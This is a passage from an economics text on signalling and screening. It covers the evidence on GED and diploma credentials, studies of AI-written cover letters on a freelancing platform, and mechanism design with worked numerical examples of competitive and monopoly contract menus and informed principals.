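Everyone in the second row has a GED, so the $305 measures how much higher pay generally was in the first group of states. Subtracting it leaves a gain of $1,473 from the credential, or about 19%. A second comparison, between New York and Florida and the four states with the lowest pass mark, gave $1,531. A third replaced New York and Florida with other states and gave $907, or about 10%. The $907 estimate is probably too low, because some of the people counted in that comparison as having no GED retook the tests and passed.

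The design assumes that people with equal scores have equal skills, which could be false if able candidates in lenient states did just enough to pass. When Tyler and colleagues adjusted for this under their most pessimistic assumption, the first estimate fell to $612 and the second only to $1,374, though with very wide margins of error. They found no sign that dropouts moved to states with easier standards. Further education could explain little of the gain, because the least skilled GED holders went on to complete only about a sixth of a year of college, which would raise their pay by less than 1%.

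The timing is more puzzling. In the first comparison, GED holders earned less than their counterparts for two years and pulled ahead only later. A signal should be most useful when employers know least about a worker, so the gain should appear early and then shrink. The credential may have helped people get jobs that trained them, in which case the signal would still have led to the gain, but with a delay.

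For minority candidates, none of the three comparisons showed a significant effect. *Signaling and Screening* gives two possible reasons. Many minority men take the GED tests in prison, and the stigma of prison may cancel out the benefit of the credential. Others take them because a welfare programme requires it, so employers may see a GED as a sign of being in one. The same credential can then be worth different amounts to equally productive people, as in Spence's example with men and women.

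### At the pass mark for a diploma

A high school diploma allows a similar test. Some states require students to pass an exit exam to earn one, and luck plays a large part in whether a borderline student passes. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared the later earnings of students who barely passed and barely failed, and found little evidence that the diploma had value as a signal. In an earlier version with the same title, Martorell and Clark (2010) could rule out an earnings gain of 8% in each state they studied, and a gain of more than 5% or 6% when they combined the states.

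If employers saw only whether a worker had a diploma, they would pay a student who barely passed as much as the average graduate, so a tiny difference in skill would produce a large jump in pay at the pass mark. The lack of such a jump suggests that employers learn about skill in other ways, or that they don't think the diploma indicates much. However, students on both sides of the pass mark had stayed in high school and could tell employers so. In Spence's model the signal is the education itself, and these students all had about the same amount. The result therefore limits how much the diploma itself could raise pay, but it doesn't show whether years of schooling work as a signal.

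The diploma and GED results differ less than they appear to. Allowing for sampling error, the $1,473 estimate is compatible with a gain of about 2% to 36%, and the $1,531 estimate with a gain of about 6% to 33%. The low end of each range is near or below the largest gain that Martorell and Clark could not rule out. The two credentials may also have different effects. A GED distinguishes its holder from other dropouts, and employers may have little other information about dropouts.

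Later work on the GED has been less favourable to signalling. Texas raised its pass mark in 1997, and Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, compared dropouts who had passed under the old mark with others who had the same scores but failed under the new one. They found no evidence of a gain. They suggest that this may be because the Texas pass mark had been low for so long, which would make sense if employers there had learned not to expect much of GED holders. But the 2000 study did find a gain, and Texas supplied more than half of its candidates from the four most lenient states. Heckman, Humphries and Mader (2010), in *The GED*, reviewed the whole literature and concluded that the certificate had minimal value in the labour market. The 19% gain for white dropouts at the margin of passing is therefore an exception, and weak support for a general claim that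 credentials pay because they are signals.

### Staying ahead of the people below

In 1986, Kevin Lang and David Kropp tested a different prediction, about how much schooling people get. In the least-cost separating outcome, the three types of worker, with productivity 1, 2 and 3, get 0, 1 and 3 units of education. Suppose a law now requires everyone to get at least half a unit.

- Type 1 gets 0.5 units and nets 0.5.
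- Type 2 now needs 1.5 units, because type 1 would net more than 0.5 by copying anything less.
- Type 3 needs 3.5 units, because type 2 now nets only 1.25 and would copy anything less.

The law raises everybody's education by half a unit, although types 2 and 3 already had more than it requires. If education raised wages only by teaching skills, and the law did not change what those skills were worth, types 2 and 3 would have no reason to get more.

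According to *Signaling and Screening*, Lang and Kropp compared enrolment across states and years with different school-leaving ages. Enrolment rose among 16-year-olds, whom the laws affected directly. As signalling theory predicts, it also rose among 17- and 18-year-olds, whom the laws did not bind.

According to the notes, Lang and Kropp's test is fairly weak. It assumes that the return to education is the same in every state, and it could mislead if abler people are more likely to move. A state that makes teenagers stay in school may also be improving its schools, and a student who has to stay until 16 may find it easier to continue past that age. Lang and Kropp also did not measure whether employers pay for the signal. Still, their finding is compatible with the diploma result, because older students may stay on to distinguish themselves by their years of schooling even if the certificate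 adds nothing.

### When cover letters became cheap

The credential studies vary who has a signal but not its cost. Spence's theory is mainly about cost, and in 2023 the cost of one signal, the tailored cover letter, suddenly fell on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs. Workers there bid for each job with a price and a cover letter. On 19 April the company introduced a generative AI tool that wrote a letter for a particular job with one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it.

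*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analysed 5.8 million bids on programming and marketing jobs from the three months before the launch and the five months after it. It scored each letter's "tailoring", meaning how far its distinctive words overlapped with those in the job post. Before the tool existed, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than others for the same job was about 17% more likely to win it.

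Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic gained the most from access to it, so the gap between weak and strong writers narrowed. Employers reacted quickly. The link between tailoring and callbacks, meaning private chats with the employer, weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises reviews of past jobs, strengthened by 22%.

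The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters written without the tool, falling by 36%, compared with 70% for letters that used it. We would expect this if employers often can't tell the two kinds apart and so have to discount both. Some of the "unassisted" letters may also have come from ChatGPT, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the platform launched its tool. The 52% figure compares the whole market before and after that launch, so the platform's tool may not be responsible for all of the fall.

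These results support the central part of Spence's account. Employers could learn from a tailored letter while tailoring was harder for some workers than for others, and tailoring lost much of its value as a signal when that difference shrank. His explanation that employers learn through repeated rounds of hiring fits less well, because few employers on Freelancer.com hire repeatedly and the decline began within a month. The decline was 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before and 28% among those who had not. Even newcomers must have realized that something had changed, perhaps from news about AI or from the number of polished letters they received.

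### Who loses when a signal disappears

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. But these totals could stay the same while different people got the jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examine this possibility with data on coding jobs from the same platform. They used a language model to judge how well each application fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before AI tools spread, an application one standard deviation better raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Better applications reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the tools spread, application quality no longer predicted completion, and among letters written with the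 platform's tool, those that took more effort scored lower.

To find out who had benefited from the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a version of Spence's model, in which employers see the application but not the effort behind it, to data from before AI. They then recalculated the equilibrium without written applications, so that employers could judge workers only by their prices and visible characteristics such as reputation. Workers in the top fifth of ability would get hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages would fall by 5% and workers' total surplus by 4%, while employers would gain slightly because lower wages would more than make up for weaker hires.

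Without the signal, total surplus would fall by about 1%, even though workers would no longer spend time on applications. Banning the signal raised total surplus in the worker example, but here the signal also helps employers find the workers they value most. Without it, workers compete on price, and abler workers can't bid as low because they tend to have higher costs.

The two studies disagree about how well reputation can replace the letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that it partly replaced them and kept the hiring rate steady. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers who rely on them learn almost nothing about how able an applicant is. Both could be right about hiring rates, since Galdin and Silbert's model predicts a fall of only 1.5% even if the signal vanishes. The 19% and 14% figures are predictions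 from a model that assumes Spence's mechanism, not counts of who lost work after 2023, when AI may also have made weaker programmers more productive.

Neither study can show how much of the return to a degree comes from signalling. A degree takes years to earn, rather than the minutes it takes to write a cover letter, and students keep what they learned even if a tool writes their letters. The studies also can't show that the market was in the least-cost equilibrium, or that strong applicants were wasting effort.

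### When assistance leaves a signal informative

Letters can still be informative when AI makes them easier for everyone to write. If strong applicants keep an advantage, they can distinguish themselves by writing more. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies this with a model in which AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, and employers can't see who used it. The outcome depends on both what AI companies charge and what their tools can do.

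The worker example can illustrate both possibilities if we replace education with the quality of a letter. Without AI, each unit of quality costs the low type 1 and the high type 1/2. With AI, the only effort is editing, which costs the low type 0.10 per unit and the high type 0.08. Running the AI costs its provider 0.1 per unit.

If several companies offer the same tool, competition pushes the price down to 0.1 per unit with no membership fee. A unit of quality then costs the low type 0.20 and the high type 0.18. High types can still separate, but they now need 5 units instead of 1, which costs them 0.90 instead of 0.50. Employers learn as much as they did without AI, and the high types are worse off. Vaccari makes the general point that the extra signalling can outweigh the savings in production.

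Now suppose there is a single provider, which charges a membership fee of 0.27 and nothing for use. Joining is worthwhile for a low type from 0.3 units, where the fee plus 0.03 for editing equals the 0.3 cost of writing by hand. A high type saves less by joining, so she writes by hand up to about 0.64 units. Suppose also that 40% of workers are high types, and that everyone sends a letter with 0.3 units of quality and earns 1.4.

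For a high type who wants to stand out, a slightly better letter costs 0.5 per unit, but it costs a low type with a membership only 0.1. This reverses single crossing, so employers have no reason to credit a slightly better letter to a high type. Her extra cost would fall below a low type's only beyond 7.5 units, and by then she would be spending 0.72 more than in the pool to raise her wage by 0.6. The pool therefore survives even the D1 refinement. Both types are also better off in the pool than under competition. The low type nets 1.1 instead of 1, and the high type 1.25 instead of 1.1.

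Vaccari also gives applicants a second signal that AI can't easily imitate, such as a supervised work trial, in which high types have a larger cost advantage than with the letter. High types then use the trial first and rely on the letter only if the trial is too short to deter imitation. Everyone can pool only by using the trial to its full length, because otherwise a high type could reveal herself by doing a little more. Longer trials can therefore break up a pool, although some low types may still imitate high types.

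Requiring longer trials can also backfire. In response, a single provider of assistance may stop selling it to high types who separate and start selling it to low types who pool. Employers then learn less than before.

Like a costly signal, a reputation score on Freelancer.com is hard to fake, but a worker can't produce one when she applies. She has to earn it through earlier jobs, which are harder to get when employers rely more on past reviews. Cui and colleagues expect the loss of written signals to hurt first-time job seekers and college applicants more, because they have no comparable record to show.

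## What changes when the uninformed side moves first?

A freelancer who writes a cover letter has to guess how employers will read it. An employer could remove the guesswork by announcing terms in advance, such as $40 an hour for anyone who first completes a short unpaid trial and $25 for anyone who doesn't. Workers would then choose between known terms, and the employer would learn about the workers from their choices, which is called screening. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 prize with Spence, for showing that poorly informed people can get information from better-informed ones by offering such a menu.

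Screening is a simple kind of mechanism design, with the employer as the principal and the worker as the agent. The employer doesn't know the worker's type but can commit to rules, and the worker does whatever suits her best under them.

### The revelation principle

A mechanism turns agents' messages, such as bids, application forms or choices from a list, into outcomes. A principal can't compare every possible mechanism, but the revelation principle lets her consider only direct mechanisms in which agents report their types and have no reason to lie. With one of these, she can achieve any outcome that she could achieve in an equilibrium of any other mechanism.

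1. Take any mechanism, and let g(m) be the outcome that follows message m. In equilibrium, type t sends her best message, m*(t), and gets g(m*(t)).
2. Replace this with a direct mechanism. The agent reports a type t, and the principal carries out g(m*(t)), which is what that type got before.
3. Suppose type t would gain by claiming to be type t′. Then she prefers g(m*(t′)) to g(m*(t)), so she would also have gained in the original mechanism by sending m*(t′). But m*(t) was her best message. She therefore has no reason to lie, and every type gets the same outcome as before.

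With several agents, the same argument applies to what each of them expects on average, given the others' types and messages.

However elaborate an employer's recruitment process is, then, it can do no better with two types of worker than a pair of contracts, (e_L, w_L) for low types and (e_H, w_H) for high types. Each contract states an amount of education and a wage. The contracts have to satisfy the incentive constraints, which now read:

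w_L − e_L ≥ w_H − e_H for the low type,

w_H − e_H/2 ≥ w_L − e_L/2 for the high type.

They must also satisfy participation constraints, which ensure that each type prefers its contract to turning the employer down. If the low type could get r_L elsewhere and the high type r_H, these are

w_L − e_L ≥ r_L and w_H − e_H/2 ≥ r_H.

The two incentive constraints combine into

(e_H − e_L)/2 ≤ w_H − w_L ≤ e_H − e_L.

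The extra pay for high types must be enough to compensate them for the extra education, but not enough to compensate low types for it. No menu that assigns high types less education than low types can meet this condition.

When there are several agents, the direct mechanism given by the revelation principle may have other equilibria besides the truthful one, as Whitmeyer (2026) points out in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*. In one example, two agents each report a type, and each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria. The principal could eliminate the lying equilibrium by adding a third message that agents always prefer to a lie, but that is worse than the truth once nobody lies. The mechanism would then no longer be direct, and no direct mechanism does as well for her unless she can count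 on the agents to be truthful.

Whitmeyer proves that the principle holds in every setting only if the principal assumes that agents will play the equilibrium she likes best. Without that assumption, a principal who can choose payments freely can still get as close as she likes to the same payoff by using a direct mechanism in which truth-telling is the only equilibrium. With a single worker, the only ambiguity is which of two equally good contracts the worker will pick, and the employer can settle that by making one slightly better.

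### Why off-path beliefs stop mattering

Rasmusen explains that a screening model doesn't have to specify what employers believe about workers with unexpected amounts of education. A worker who sees an unexpected menu of contracts knows her own type and can read the terms, so she picks the contract she likes best. She doesn't need to infer anything about the employer from the menu, because the employer has no private information. The employer may well learn something from her choice, but by then the contract has fixed her wage.

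The model has to assume that workers would choose sensibly from every menu, including menus no employer offers. Stiglitz and Weiss (1990) show in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* what can happen without this assumption. Suppose all workers get eight years of schooling whatever employers offer. Then no employer gains by rewarding any other amount, and eight years is a Nash equilibrium. Knowing what workers want is enough to rule out this equilibrium, without any refinement of beliefs.

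Screening's simplicity depends on a stronger assumption about commitment, that the employer can insist on education even when both sides would rather skip it. Suppose a high type signs a contract for 1 unit of education and a wage of 2, which nets her 1.5. The employer now knows her type, so the education has no further use. If they agreed to skip it and set the wage at 1.8, she would gain 0.3 and the employer would gain 0.2. But if workers expected employers to do this, low types would sign the same contract, and it would no longer separate the two types.

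### Employers who compete with contracts

In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976), several uninformed insurers make offers at once to customers who privately know whether their risk of an accident is high or low. An equilibrium is a set of contracts in which no contract loses money and no insurer could profit by adding another, assuming the other insurers don't change their offers. In the only possible equilibrium, high-risk customers get full cover at a price that reflects their risk. Low-risk customers pay less per unit of cover but can buy only partial cover, because a full policy at that price would attract high-risk customers too. Accepting partial cover separates low-risk customers from high-risk ones, just as education separates high-type workers from low-type ones.

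The worker example leads to the same result. Suppose first that employers offer a single contract to everyone. Competition would push the wage up to 1 + p, which is 1.4 if p = 0.4, and would remove any required education. But a rival could then offer a wage of 1.9 for 0.8 units of education. High types would net 1.5 and accept, low types would net only 1.1 and refuse, and the rival would earn 0.1 on each worker. The other employers would be left paying 1.4 to workers who produce 1. A rival can attract the high types away from any single contract in this way, so pooling is impossible.

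If the types take different contracts, each contract must break even. Competition for low types leads to (0, 1), meaning no education and a wage of 1. High types must earn 2, and their contract must require at least 1 unit of education to keep low types away. If employers asked for 1.8 units, a rival could ask for 1.2 and pay 1.95. High types would net 1.35 instead of 1.1, low types would still stay away, and the rival would make a profit. So only the menu of (0, 1) and (1, 2), the least-cost separating outcome, can survive. Competition selects it here without the intuitive criterion. Spence's example in which employers ask more education of women than of men could not last in this market either, since any employer could profit by asking women for less.

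The menu survives only if p is at most 1/2. High types net 1.5 from (1, 2), so an employer can break the menu by offering everyone a single wage above 1.5 without education. The offer is profitable if the wage is below the average worker's output, 1 + p, and a wage that meets both conditions exists exactly when p > 1/2. For example, if p = 0.9, the average worker produces 1.9, so an employer who offers everyone 1.7 makes 0.2 on each. High types prefer this to 1.5, and low types prefer it to 1. But this offer can't be an equilibrium either, because a rival could attract only the high types with a wage of 1.9 for 0.3 units of education. The market therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where employers don't randomise.

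In the signalling game, separation remains an equilibrium at p = 0.9 because no employer can make the pooling offer before workers choose their education. As Rasmusen notes, employers can only react to that choice. When only low types lack education, an employer who paid uneducated workers 1.7 would lose 0.7 on each.

An employer could also try to break the separating menu by offering two contracts at once and using profits from one to cover losses on the other. Suppose an employer raises the low type's wage from 1 to 1.1, which makes low types less eager to copy high types. If p = 0.4, covering the cost takes 0.15 from each high type's wage. High types then need 0.25 units less education, but this saves them only 0.125, so they would not accept. High types gain from subsidising low types only if p exceeds 1/2, so this possibility changes nothing in the worker example. In the insurance market,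 where customers dislike risk, Rothschild and Stiglitz show that a subsidised pair of policies can break a separating equilibrium that would otherwise survive.

An equilibrium can fail to exist when bad types are rare, and also when types are so similar that separating them isn't worthwhile. Rothschild and Stiglitz report a result of Riley's that with a continuum of accident probabilities, an equilibrium never exists, because some customers always have nearly the same risk. The worker example also has no equilibrium if productivity is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Even the best workers net only 1.25 on the separating wage schedule, so an employer could attract everyone with a wage of 1.3 and make an average profit of 0.2.

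### Attempts to restore an equilibrium

A general theorem of Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin implies that games of this kind usually have an equilibrium in which firms choose their menus at random. Kreps and Sobel say such an equilibrium lacks appeal in many of the markets economists want to model. Other theorists changed the assumption about what a firm expects its rivals to do after it makes a new offer. With p = 0.9, these changes work as follows.

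- Charles Wilson assumed that rivals withdraw any contract that starts losing money. The pool at a wage of 1.9 is then an equilibrium. A rival could lure away the high types by paying 1.99 for 0.15 units of education, but the pooling contract would lose money and disappear. Low types would then join the rival too, and it would be paying 1.99 to workers who produce 1.9 on average.
- Riley assumed that rivals can respond with new contracts. The separating menu is then an equilibrium at any p. An employer who tries to break it by offering everyone 1.7 has to expect another employer to take the high types with 1.9 for 0.3 units.
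- Martin Hellwig added a final stage in which employers can refuse applicants. If a rival lures away the high types, the other employers will turn away the low types who still apply for the pooling contract. Low types expect this and follow the high types, so luring them away doesn't pay. Kreps and Sobel report that with two types, the only strategically stable outcome is the pooling contract that high types like best, here a wage of 1.9 and no education.

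Rothschild and Stiglitz call Wilson's idea "a peculiar halfway house", because firms drop contracts in response to a new offer but never add any. They also doubt that a single firm in a competitive market would consider such reactions. A bigger problem is that the repairs disagree, since two predict that nobody gets an education and one predicts that nine workers in ten do. Hellwig (1986), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Competition in Markets*, concludes that seemingly minor changes to the model greatly affect what "competition" produces.

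These results also require exclusive contracts. If customers can secretly buy several small policies, an insurer can't separate low-risk from high-risk customers by limiting the cover in the low-risk policy, because high-risk customers could buy that policy from several firms. In *Competitive Nonlinear Pricing under Adverse Selection*, a survey of such markets, Attar, Mariotti and Salanié (2022) find only one outcome that a new firm could not profitably disrupt. Both types buy some cover at a price based on their average risk, and high-risk customers buy additional cover at a price based on their own risk. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko reach the same outcome in a model where firms and customers choose what to disclose about their contracts, and an equilibrium always exists in that model. Exclusivity is a more natural assumption for an employee with one full-time job than for a freelancer with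 many clients.

### A single employer

If only one employer makes offers, no rival can make its menu unprofitable, so an optimal menu always exists. Kreps and Sobel trace this version to a 1977 paper by Stiglitz, which showed that the employer's problem has the same form as a monopolist's when it charges different prices for different quantities.

Suppose that workers who turn the employer down can earn 0.5 if they are low types and 1.2 if they are high types. The employer could offer everyone a wage of 1.2 without education. Everyone would accept, and the average profit would be

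1 + p − 1.2 = p − 0.2.

This pays low types 0.7 more than they need. To avoid that, the employer can offer them (0, 0.5) and ask for education in return for higher pay. The contract (e, w) for high types must net them at least 1.2, and low types must not gain by taking it:

w − e/2 ≥ 1.2 and w − e ≤ 0.5.

The cheapest contract that satisfies both conditions makes each an equality, so e = 1.4 and w = 1.9. The employer earns 0.5 on each low type and 0.1 on each high type, an average of

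0.5(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.5 − 0.4p.

The menu earns more than the flat wage if 0.5 − 0.4p > p − 0.2, which simplifies to p < 1/2. With p = 0.4, it earns 0.34 per worker, compared with 0.2 from the flat wage. With p = 0.9, it earns 0.14, compared with 0.7.

No intermediate menu is better than both of these. Raising the low type's wage by 0.1 costs the employer 0.1 for each low type. It also lets the employer require 0.2 fewer units of education from each high type and pay that worker 0.1 less. The employer should therefore raise the low type's wage all the way to 1.2 if high types are the majority, and not at all if they are the minority.

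The employer screens only because high types have better alternatives. If both types could get 0.5 elsewhere, it would pay everyone 0.5 and learn nothing about them. When it does screen, it pays for the education, because high types net 1.2 with or without the job and the wage must cover the 0.7 each spends on studying. The single employer also demands 1.4 units of education, compared with 1 under competition, because low types who net only 0.5 are more tempted to copy high types.

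Rasmusen argues that an employer will often want to move first if it can. Suppose job applicants show they are serious by memorising the names of the company's last four presidents, when learning two would be enough to put off anyone who wasn't serious. The company can announce that two will do. If every applicant, good or bad, researches the company for fear of looking uninterested, it can tell them not to bother and offer a slightly lower salary in return. But sometimes the research does separate good applicants from bad, yet takes more effort than the sorting is worth. Only an employer without competitors could then end the practice alone. If an employer with rivals ignored the research, good applicants would go to a company that rewarded it, and bad ones would stay.

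*Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) finds that monopoly has a similar advantage among schools, which decide how students can signal to employers. In one version of the model, a single school avoids all wasteful effort by charging a fee equal to a high type's entire output, which discourages low types from enrolling. If two or more schools compete for students, every equilibrium involves some wasted effort.

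### Comparing the two orders of play

In the worker example, letting the uninformed side move first removes the less plausible equilibria of the signalling game. Of the pooling, hybrid and separating equilibria, only separation at 1 unit survives when p = 0.4. When p = 0.9, there is no equilibrium unless employers randomise.

Stiglitz and Weiss found that this is not always so, contrary to a claim they traced to a 1976 paper by Spence. In a signalling game, every contract breaks even because employers bid for workers whose education they have already seen. In a screening game, an employer may keep a contract that loses money because the workers who take it might otherwise switch to one of its profitable contracts and make that one unprofitable. An equilibrium can therefore include both profitable and loss-making contracts when employers move first, but not when workers do.

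Stiglitz and Weiss prove that, under a condition resembling single crossing and some technical assumptions, every contract breaks even in the screening game too. Every outcome of the screening game is then also an outcome of the signalling game, but not the other way round. They explain that a worker who deviates in the signalling game may be punished severely, because employers may adopt the most pessimistic belief about her, whereas workers offered an unexpected menu of contracts choose what is best for them.

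The comparison depends on what employers can write into a contract. Stiglitz and Weiss rule out contracts in which the wage for a given level of education depends on how many workers choose each level. Such a contract would let an employer that had moved first still respond to workers' behaviour, which would blur the distinction between the two games.

The order of moves in a real market isn't always obvious. Students usually choose their schooling before they meet any particular employer, but they are responding to wages that employers already pay. Stiglitz and Weiss call the order of moves in Spence's original paper "somewhat ambiguous". For Rothschild and Stiglitz, the answer depends on how quickly firms can compete by offering new contracts. They consider Spence's wide range of equilibria reasonable for education, where the delays are long, but less convincing for insurance or credit.

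### The same market played both ways

In *Job-market signaling and screening*, Kübler, Müller and Normann (2008) had 126 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, play either a signalling game or a screening game for 48 rounds. A worker's ability was 10 or 50 with equal probability. Education added nothing to output and cost low-ability workers 45 points and high-ability workers 9. Two or three employers bid for each worker, and participants switched between the two roles. In the signalling game, employers bid after seeing whether the worker had an education, while in the screening game they offered separate wages for workers with and without an education before the worker chose whether to get one.

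The signalling game has a pooling equilibrium, in which nobody gets an education and everyone earns 30. It also has a separating equilibrium, in which only high types get an education, and they earn 50 while low types earn 10. The screening game has only the separating equilibrium. The table shows what happened in the last six or eight rounds.

| Game | High types educated | Low types educated | Wage without education | Wage with education | Separating outcomes | Pooling outcomes |
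|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling, two employers | 65% | 0% | 13.6 | 29.4 | 53% | 4% |
| Signalling, three employers | 83% | 8% | 19.8 | 40.9 | 54% | 18% |
| Screening, two employers | 92% | 15% | 22.3 | 41.3 | 43% | 25% |
| Screening, three employers | 62% | 0% | 27.3 | 43.0 | 39% | 50% |

High types got an education much more often than low types in all four versions, and educated workers earned more. But separation was incomplete. Surprisingly, the game whose only equilibrium was separating produced fewer separating outcomes.

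The surprising result comes more from wages than from workers' choices. Kübler and her co-authors counted a low type without education as "separating" if she earned less than 20 and as "pooling" if she earned between 20 and 40. Employers paid uneducated workers more in the screening sessions, so many low types moved from "separating" to "pooling" even though they behaved as theory predicts. How often workers got an education did not differ significantly between the two games. The shares of separating outcomes over all 48 rounds were also close, at 42% and 38% with signalling and 37% and 41% with screening. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the order of moves changes how well education sorts workers.

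Workers had an easier task when employers moved first. In these screening sessions, workers saw the wages before choosing, and about 90% of their decisions were the most profitable ones. Moving first also seems to have made employers compete harder when there were only two of them. With signalling, two employers paid educated workers just 29.4 in the final rounds and made about 20 points on each worker. Kübler and colleagues suggest that two employers may find it easier to keep wages low with signalling because each has only one wage to set.

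### Costly signals as a sorting tool

A principal who commits to rules can still use costly signals. Universities award places by test scores, and public bodies award grants by the quality of applications. They often can't charge money instead, because the law forbids it or the people who most deserve the resource can't pay. Li and Qiu (2023), in *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling*, study how a planner should use such signals to allocate scarce items while wasting as little effort as possible. Unlike in Spence's market, the signal brings a reward even if everyone could already work out who would send it, because the planner has promised the item to whoever meets the rule.

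In Li and Qiu's main example, two people each value a single item at 1. Each person's type θ is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, and the planner wants the higher type to have the item, with ties broken at random. A signal s is free up to the sender's own type, but a larger one costs her (s − θ)²/2. For example, a student with good tutoring can reach a certain test score without effort, but has to work for a higher one.

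The planner can spare the loser from signalling by asking both people for their types, picking a winner, and requiring a costly signal only from her. Li and Qiu call this coordination. The winner's signal must be large enough to deter low types from claiming to be high types. In their version, a winning high type must send √2, or about 1.41, and a high type expects a payoff of 0.44. In a contest, by contrast, both people signal without knowing who will win. A high type sends a signal of 1, a low type sends 0, and the high type expects 0.625. Low types expect 0.25 under both rules.

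That comparison somewhat understates how well coordination does, because a signal of √2 is large enough to deter lying even by someone who knows the other person's type. If people know only their own type, a signal of about 1.15 is enough. The high type's expected payoff then rises to 0.59, which leaves the contest still better, but by much less.

The contest does better because the two types regard uncertainty differently. A high type who is asked for a signal of 1.15 only when she wins, which happens three quarters of the time, would be equally willing to send about 1.07 whether or not she wins. For a low type pretending to be a high type, the equivalent certain signal is only 1. If the planner asks every high type for a certain signal of 1.07, high types are no worse off, and the signal is larger than it needs to be to deter low types from copying them. The planner can therefore reduce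 it to 1, which benefits the high types. Li and Qiu prove that a contest-like rule is best whenever higher types would accept a larger certain signal in place of the same uncertain one. If costs enter everyone's payoff in the same way that money does, the two approaches give people the same payoffs.

The contest must not reward every small difference between signals. If a larger signal always won, a high type could send slightly more than 1, avoid any tie, and raise her payoff to almost 0.875. High types would then try to outdo one another. The planner can prevent this by treating all signals of 1 or more as equal. Li and Qiu recommend such coarse rankings, which reduce unnecessary effort by putting different performances in the same tier.

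## What if the designer has private information?

If an employer has no private information, a worker can judge even an unusual menu of contracts by its terms alone. But the player who sets the terms often knows something that matters to the other side. Economists call such a player an informed principal. One example is a seller who knows how reliable her machine is and decides what warranty to offer.

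Suppose the machine is worth 10 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks down. Good machines break down 10% of the time and bad ones 40%, and the two kinds are equally common. A buyer who doesn't mind risk would pay 7.5 for a machine of unknown quality. Now the seller promises to pay him 5 if it breaks down. He thinks the chance of that is 25%, so the promise is worth 1.25 to him and he would pay 8.75. If he also takes the offer as proof that the machine is good, he would pay 9.5. *Neo-Optimum* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2025) points out that a warranty can therefore raise the price in two ways, through the cover it provides and what it leads the buyer to believe.

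Whether the buyer should believe it depends on what else the seller could have offered. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied a single seller whose buyers dislike risk and can't affect the chance of a breakdown. She can always offer a full warranty, which here pays the buyer 10 if the product breaks down. The buyer then gets 10 whether or not the product works, so he will pay 10 regardless of its quality. After paying for breakdowns, a good seller nets 9 and a bad one 6, the most each could get from a buyer who knew the product's quality.

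Suppose the seller instead asks for 9.3 with a warranty of 5. A good seller would net 8.8 instead of 9, but a bad seller would net 7.3 instead of 6. Only a bad seller gains from this offer, so the buyer should conclude that the machine is bad. A bad machine with that warranty is worth at most 8 to him, so he refuses. In Grossman's equilibrium every seller offers the full warranty. The buyer could tell good machines from bad ones by their contracts if better firms offered longer warranties. Here he can't, but the full warranty protects him either way.

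A full warranty also gives the buyer no reason to look after the machine. *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard* (Lutz, 1989) shows that when buyers choose how well to maintain a product, a seller may signal high quality with a low warranty and a low price. Suppose good machines break down 10% of the time with careful use and 55% without it, while for bad machines the rates are 50% and 60%. Careful use costs the buyer 1.2.

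| Offer | Buyer takes care? | Good seller nets | Bad seller nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10, warranty 10 | No | 4.5 | 4 |
| Price 6.5, warranty 5 | Yes, if he thinks the machine is good | 6 | 4 |

The good seller prefers the second offer, and the bad seller gains nothing by copying it. The smaller warranty makes the buyer careful, which greatly reduces the cost of covering a good machine but not a bad one.

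### Constraints that depend on the proposal

When the principal has private information, her proposal can change what the agents believe, and their incentive and participation constraints depend on those beliefs. She therefore can't find her best mechanism as an uninformed principal can, by listing the constraints and then choosing the mechanism she prefers among those that satisfy them.

Mylovanov and Tröger illustrate this with a version of the worker example in which the worker is the principal. She proposes a contract to an employer before getting any education, and gets the education only if the employer accepts. Since only she knows her type, the contract can let her choose between two options, (e_L, w_L) for a low type and (e_H, w_H) for a high type. The employer will accept if

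b(2 − w_H) + (1 − b)(1 − w_L) ≥ 0,

where b is the probability it assigns to a high type after seeing the proposal. Take a flat wage of 1.4 with no education. It meets the condition if b is at least 0.4, but b depends on which types would propose a flat wage, and that depends on what other proposals the employer would accept. The worker is playing a signalling game in which the signals are whole mechanisms.

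If the agents also have private information or choose how hard to work, the proposal may affect how they behave as well as whether they accept. For example, a bonus might make an agent suspect that the job is unpleasant.

### Why every type can make the same proposal

In *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, Myerson (1983) described the principal's dilemma: she must choose the same mechanism whatever her type to conceal what she knows, but her type may affect which mechanism she wants. He answered with the inscrutability principle, that we can assume without loss of generality that all types propose the same mechanism. The argument starts with an equilibrium in which different types propose different mechanisms, M₁, M₂ and so on, and agents who see Mₖ form the belief bₖ.

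1. Combine the proposals into one large mechanism, in which the principal first picks one of M₁, M₂ and so on, and the players then carry it out.
2. Let every type propose this large mechanism. The proposal reveals nothing, so the agents keep their prior.
3. After the agents accept, each type picks the mechanism that she would have proposed before. Agents who see her pick Mₖ form the belief bₖ and act as they did before, so every type gets the same payoff.
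4. The agents were willing to accept each Mₖ when they believed bₖ. Their prior is the average of these beliefs, weighted by how often the principal picks each mechanism, so they are also willing to accept the whole package.

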